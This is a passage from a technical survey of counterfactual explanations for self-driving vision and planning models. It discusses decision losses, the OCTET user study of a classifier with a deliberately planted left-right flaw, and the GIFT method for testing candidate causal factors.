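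$$L_{\text{decision}}=-\log\Big(1-\max_{j\in J}s_j\Big).$$

The loss is small only when the detector has low confidence in every overlapping box. Deleting the car would achieve this but explain nothing, so the user would have to freeze the spatial parameters of the car's blob. Even then, the search could make the car look like road. A person would have to confirm that the car is still visible before counting the miss as the detector's error.

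For a planner, which outputs a future path, the user could draw a complete target path. This has the same drawback as a hand-drawn mask, since the planner may never produce that exact path. A threshold is easier to satisfy. If $d(x)$ is the distance that the planned path covers in the next three seconds and $d^*$ is the most that the user wants it to cover, the loss could be

$$L_{\text{decision}}=\max\big(0,\;d(x)-d^*\big).$$

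If the planned distance is 15 metres and the limit is 5, the loss starts at 10 and reaches zero once the planner slows enough to cut the distance to 5 metres. Slowing the planner further doesn't lower the loss, so this loss doesn't keep favouring larger edits the way cross-entropy does.

The recent studies closest to this goal change something other than the photograph, or choose their edits without searching through the planner. *CounterScene* (2026) looks for the one road user whose behaviour keeps a traffic scene safe, such as a driver who gives way, and minimally changes that road user's path to make the scene dangerous. It alters paths instead of images, and its target is a dangerous situation rather than a particular planner output.

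*CausalDriveBench* (2026) describes the change in words and leaves the image as it is. In one question, a driving model is asked what would have happened if a parked truck had drifted half a lane towards the centre line. The model must answer yes or no and give its own positions at half-second intervals. The answer shows how the model handles a hypothetical description, and the model might respond differently to a camera image showing the truck in its new position.

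*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* edits camera images, with a vision-language model proposing each edit based partly on a detector's list of objects. It also measures the edit's effect inside the planner, using a sparse autoencoder to break activations into features. This could show that a new traffic light changes those features even if the planned path stays the same.

A search through a planner would also have to keep its edits consistent when the planner takes several cameras or a sequence of frames. Moving a car in one frame but not the next would make it appear to jump impossibly. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* addresses a related problem, predicting video for a different path of the camera car. Its method shifts the recorded pixels to where the camera would have seen them from the new path, and a frozen world model fills in only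 what the recording doesn't cover. Because the world model can blur the shifted pixels, the method restores them in the final video. A planner explanation could similarly use geometry to position a moved car in each frame and a generator to fill in the road behind it.

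## What people learn about a model from the explanations

Success rates and FID don't measure whether a counterfactual teaches the viewer anything about the model, so Zemni and colleagues tested whether people who had studied OCTET's counterfactuals for some photographs could predict the model's output on others. This ability, called simulatability, is a convenient measure of understanding because researchers can check the predictions against the model's outputs without knowing how the network works internally.

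### Predicting a classifier with a planted flaw

The study used a classifier trained on BDD-OIA to decide whether a car can turn right. Zemni and colleagues deliberately gave it a flaw so that a car on either side of the road could lead it to output "cannot turn right", although only obstacles on the right should matter.

Forty volunteers, recruited for their familiarity with deep learning, filled in an online form without supervision. They were randomly split into two groups of 20. Both groups first studied 16 photographs with the classifier's decision for each, and one group also saw an OCTET counterfactual for each photograph. Both groups then predicted the classifier's output on 12 new photographs without counterfactuals.

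Zemni and colleagues balanced the photographs so that half of the classifier's decisions were wrong, and didn't tell the participants. Randomly chosen photographs would have made the task too easy, because if a classifier is right 90% of the time, a participant who judges the road correctly will match 90% of its outputs without knowing anything about it. The last two columns of the table show how many of the 12 outputs a participant would match by judging the road correctly, first without and then with knowledge of the flaw.

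| Can the car turn right? | Classifier's output | Studied | To predict | Matched by judging the road | Matched by also knowing the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Can | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No | Cannot | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No | Can | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Cannot | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | 16 | 12 | 6 | 9 |

Someone who judges the road well scores only 50%. Always giving the same answer also scores 50%, because the classifier outputs "can" for half of the photographs. The last column assumes an idealised case in which cars on the left explain every wrong "cannot" and are absent whenever the classifier correctly outputs "can".

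A single random set of photographs might be unusually easy or hard. To reduce this risk, the researchers drew five sets of 28 photographs and used the same five for both groups.

Participants who had seen counterfactuals predicted the model's output correctly for 70% of the photographs (8.4 out of 12), compared with 52.5% (6.3 out of 12) in the control group. An unpaired t-test gave a p-value of 0.0028. If the test was two-sided, this implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 29 percentage points for the difference. The explanations very probably helped, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

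Each participant then saw one more photograph, predicted the model's output and explained the choice in a few words. Participants also answered two questions, on whether they had identified any particular behaviour of the model and whether they had identified any problem or unexpected behaviour. Zemni and colleagues measured bias detection by counting the people who used the word "left" in their answers. Thirteen of the 20 people in the counterfactual group did (65%), compared with none in the control group. If the explanations had made no difference, the chance of all 13 ending up in the counterfactual group would have been about 1 in 155,000.

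These two results are probably related. In the idealised case, a participant who knows the flaw scores 75%. If the 13 who mentioned the left side had scored 75% and the other seven had scored 52.5%, like the control group, the average would have been 67%, close to the 70% observed, so most of the improvement in prediction could come from discovering the flaw. The researchers report only group averages, and readers cannot check this by comparing participants who found the flaw with those who didn't. The study therefore provides little evidence about how much counterfactuals help people predict the output of a classifier without such a flaw.

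### What the participants wrote

Counting answers that contain the word "left" is a crude way to measure understanding, since someone could use the word while describing something else. Zemni and colleagues published all the answers, however, and they support the count. Twelve of the 13 participants wrote that cars on the left affected the classifier's output, and the other participant gave the absence of cars on the left as a reason for their own prediction.

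Some answers were precise. One participant noticed that a car in the bottom left led to "can't turn right", and found this counter-intuitive because an obstacle on the right should have been the reason. Another described a "failure to distinguish between right and left" and asked whether the researchers had randomly flipped the training images without changing the labels. The flaw was deliberate, but flipping images this way could produce a similar one, and an engineer could check the training code for it within minutes.

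People who found the flaw could still make other mistakes about the model. One participant who noticed the cars on the left wrote that the model should also look to the right, although the classifier already reacted to cars there. Others thought that several brake lights made "can't turn right" more likely, or that the model needed a car ahead to judge whether there was room to turn. These claims may or may not be true. The researchers knew the right answer only for the planted flaw, so the study doesn't show how many false beliefs the counterfactuals created.

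Most of the seven who didn't mention the left side wrote about cars that were too close or about lines on the road. One thought the model gave lines more weight than vehicles, which is nearly the opposite of what the researchers had built in.

In the control group, several people noticed that something was wrong but didn't find the cause. One wrote that the model doesn't turn right even when the road seems empty, and another reported many false negatives. A third came close, writing that the output was "can't turn right" when the lane was free but there was a dense lane of parked cars. This participant didn't say which side the cars were on.

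Participants in the control group often cited yellow lines as an explanation, but they disagreed about their effect. One concluded that a double yellow line on the right always led to "cannot", while another thought such patterns did not affect the model's decisions. Sixteen photographs of busy streets differ in so many ways that several wrong explanations will fit most of the decisions. A counterfactual rules out some of these because it changes less of the scene, though reconstruction error always introduces some unintended changes.

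### Limits of the comparison

With 20 people per group, the detection rate of 65% has a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 82%. The result also may not hold for people who aren't engineers. Someone who knows that training data can be flipped is well prepared to suspect that the model confuses left and right, but a safety inspector or an ordinary driver might not be. The choice of participants is still reasonable, because engineers are probably the main users of such explanations.

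A larger gap is that no participant saw a different kind of explanation, so the results show that OCTET's counterfactuals are better than no explanation, but not that they are better than saliency maps or STEEX. The planted flaw concerns where the classifier finds its evidence, which is what saliency maps show. A map that repeatedly highlighted cars on the left might have been enough to reveal it. Saliency maps would have had more trouble with a flaw that depended on colour, such as the response to red gleams on facades that STEEX found.

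Participants with counterfactuals also saw more of the model's decisions, because each counterfactual comes with one. They studied 32 labelled images, while the control group studied 16. The additional examples could explain some of their advantage. A control group that saw 16 more photographs with their decisions would have tested this.

Explanations might also help simply by making the task more interesting. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) controlled for this in a study with 1,150 online participants, who trained on 5 images and predicted a classifier's output on 7 new ones. Some participants saw real explanations, some saw none, and a third group saw uninformative ones. The third group predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately than participants who saw no explanations. Engagement alone is therefore unlikely to explain OCTET's result, and it would hardly lead 13 people to name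 the same flaw. But the finding also means that a poor counterfactual could do harm, for example one whose visible changes come mainly from reconstruction error.

The OCTET study also didn't test participants on a classifier without the flaw, so we don't know how many would report a bias that doesn't exist. They might do so because OCTET may sometimes add cars on the left even when they hardly affect the decision. *DEXTER* (2025), which describes a method for writing textual reports about classifiers, includes such a comparison. One hundred paid workers used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate reports on two versions of a classifier, one with an injected gender bias and one without. However, these workers knew the question was about bias and only had to judge whether a report reflected it. OCTET's participants had to discover the flaw themselves, which is harder and closer to what an engineer faces.

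Some paid participants may answer carelessly. *VisionLogic* (2025) uses a similar test, in which people first learn from explained decisions and then predict new ones without explanations. It adds screening questions and attention checks, and participants must pass them all to be paid. Its control group, like OCTET's, sees images and predictions without explanations.

Counterfactuals can also teach people about the task instead of the model. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) made them by replacing a region of one photograph with a region from a photograph of another class. People learning to distinguish bird species did better when they received these explanations as well as ordinary training examples. This supports the idea that people learn from such contrasts, but teaching bird species this way requires a classifier that is mostly right, whereas the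 most useful thing people learned in OCTET's study was where the classifier was wrong.

### Why automated bias tests aren't enough

Before OCTET, researchers had used an automated test, with no users, to check whether counterfactuals reveal bias. They trained a face classifier on data in which two attributes, such as smiling and age, were correlated, so that it learned to confuse them. They then generated counterfactuals for one attribute and used another network, called an oracle, to measure whether the other attribute changed too. If adding a smile also made the face look older, the counterfactuals contained evidence of the bias.

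Zemni and colleagues object that this doesn't show whether a person would notice. A change in age is easy to spot for someone who already suspects a link between age and smiling, but harder to spot among many other changes when nobody has mentioned a bias. They cite their own results as evidence that people can miss information in the images, since 35% of those who saw counterfactuals never mentioned the left side.

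The objection is convincing in principle, but the 35% is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Participants saw one of five sets of photographs, and the researchers don't report how many counterfactuals in each set added or removed a car on the left. If one set contained few such changes, the people who saw it may have missed the flaw because their explanations barely showed it. An automated count of these changes would help show whether the explanations lacked the information or people overlooked it, so a full evaluation needs both automated tests and user studies.

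With a 35% miss rate, one person looking through 16 pairs of images is not a reliable check. Three reviewers would do better, and if their misses were independent, all three would overlook the flaw only about 4% of the time. But their misses would probably be related, particularly if they all looked at the same images. The reviewers would also report other suspicions, some of them false, and someone would have to check them.

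### Turning many explanations into a tested claim

GIFT automates this last step. Each OCTET counterfactual concerns one photograph, but an engineer usually wants to know how the classifier behaves in general. Zablocki and colleagues therefore look for changes that recur across many counterfactuals and test whether those changes affect the classifier. Their driving experiment used the same flawed "Turn Right" classifier.

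*Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025) shows three lists in which the vision-language model describes the differences between a photograph and its counterfactual. In one, the output changes from "cannot turn right" to "can turn right". A car disappears from the leftmost lane, people disappear from the left sidewalk, a traffic signal turns green, another car looks slightly redder and the camera car shifts a little to the right. Any of these differences could be the reason the output changed. The other two lists describe changes in the opposite direction, and in both of them more vehicles appear on the left. The number of vehicles on the left therefore changes in all three lists, while the signal turns green in only one.

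A language model condenses these lists into candidate factors. Its prompt includes a warning that the descriptions are noisy and a request for factors that someone could observe in an image. The prompt labels the two outputs only "class 0" and "class 1", which makes it harder for the language model to rely on general knowledge about right turns. For the driving classifier, the language model proposed 13 candidates, including plausible factors such as red traffic lights and pedestrians and doubtful ones such as many buildings.

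Measuring each factor's association with the classifier's output rules out most candidates with little computation, but association can be a misleading guide to a factor's effect. For a classifier that labels faces "old" or "young", a receding hairline had an association score of 29.9% with "old", but adding or removing one had an average effect of only 2.0%. Glasses had a lower association, 16.5%, but a larger effect, 11.5%.

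The final test therefore edits the photographs, as in the experiment with blocks and balls. Write $x^{+c}$ for a photograph $x$ after an image editor has added the factor $c$, and $x^{-c}$ for one after the editor has removed it. With $M(x)=1$ for "cannot turn right" and 0 for "can turn right", the average effect is

$$\text{CaCE}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal X|}\left(\sum_{x\in\mathcal X_{c=0}}\big[M(x^{+c})-M(x)\big]+\sum_{x\in\mathcal X_{c=1}}\big[M(x)-M(x^{-c})\big]\right),$$

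where $\mathcal X_{c=0}$ and $\mathcal X_{c=1}$ are the validation photographs without and with the factor, $\mathcal X$ is both sets together, and CaCE stands for causal concept effect. An edit that changes the output in the expected direction counts as 1, one that changes it in the opposite direction counts as −1, and one that leaves it unchanged counts as 0. A second measure, PNS, counts only the changes in the expected direction. The difference between them is therefore the share of photographs in which the edit had the opposite effect.

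| Factor proposed for "cannot turn right" | CaCE | PNS | Opposite effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 51% | 53% | 2% |
| Dense traffic in the left lane | 45% | 47% | 2% |
| Dense traffic close to the camera car | 27% | 29% | 2% |

The planted flaw is in the second row. Changing the traffic in the left lane changed the output as expected in 47% of the photographs. This is a large effect, especially because the figure could not have reached 100%. When a car on the right already leads the classifier to output "cannot", adding traffic on the left can't change the output.

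The order of the rows is harder to interpret. An editor that adds dense traffic will often put some of it in the left lane, so part of the 51% may come from the planted flaw. Zablocki and colleagues consider dense traffic a reasonable explanation, and it may be, but the figures don't separate its effect from that of the flaw. Adding the same amount of traffic only on the right, and then only on the left, would show how much each side contributes.

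### How much GIFT adds

Zablocki and colleagues tested whether the counterfactuals were necessary by asking a language model for hypotheses without them. It did not suggest the planted flaw, which makes sense because few people would expect a car on the left to prevent a right turn. The full method also depends on comparing the two images directly. When the researchers replaced the lists of differences with separate descriptions of each image, the language model missed the flaw. On the synthetic blocks and balls, this version identified 4 of 12 classifier rules, while the full method identified 11.

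The one failure among those 12 involved a classifier that detected red metal objects. The language model proposed "red object" and "metal object" as separate factors, with effects of 42.9% and 11.6%, but never the combination. When the researchers tested "red metal object" by hand, the effect was 61.6%. The final stage can reject a false hypothesis but can't supply a missing one. The researchers knew the right answer in this experiment, but an engineer with a real driving model would have to guess which factors to combine. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, reaching 78 with only 13 candidates.

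Combining factors can be worthwhile, though. For the face classifier, glasses had a PNS of 16.0% and a receding hairline had 5.0%, but together they had 25.4%. Similarly, a driving decision that depends on several conditions at once could look insensitive to each one alone.

Zablocki and colleagues compare GIFT's success with the 65% of users who found the flaw from counterfactuals alone, and conclude that automated analysis reduces human bias. A table in Zablocki's talk gives detection rates of 0% without explanations, 65% with counterfactuals and 100% with GIFT. The 0% and 65% are shares of 20 people, but the 100% appears to mean only that GIFT's output included the flaw, since the paper's table gives "Yes" instead of a percentage. The users and GIFT also had different amounts of evidence, because each user saw only 16 counterfactuals.

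A fairer comparison would give GIFT's output to people who don't know about the flaw. Zablocki and colleagues expect that anyone evaluating the model would immediately notice the line about the left lane. That is likely, because the output is a short list in plain words and readers no longer have to search through pairs of images. But they still have to recognise that "dense traffic in the left lane" is a fault while "dense traffic" may not be. If participants also received GIFT's results for a classifier without the planted flaw, the study would show whether they can tell a fault from a sensible response.
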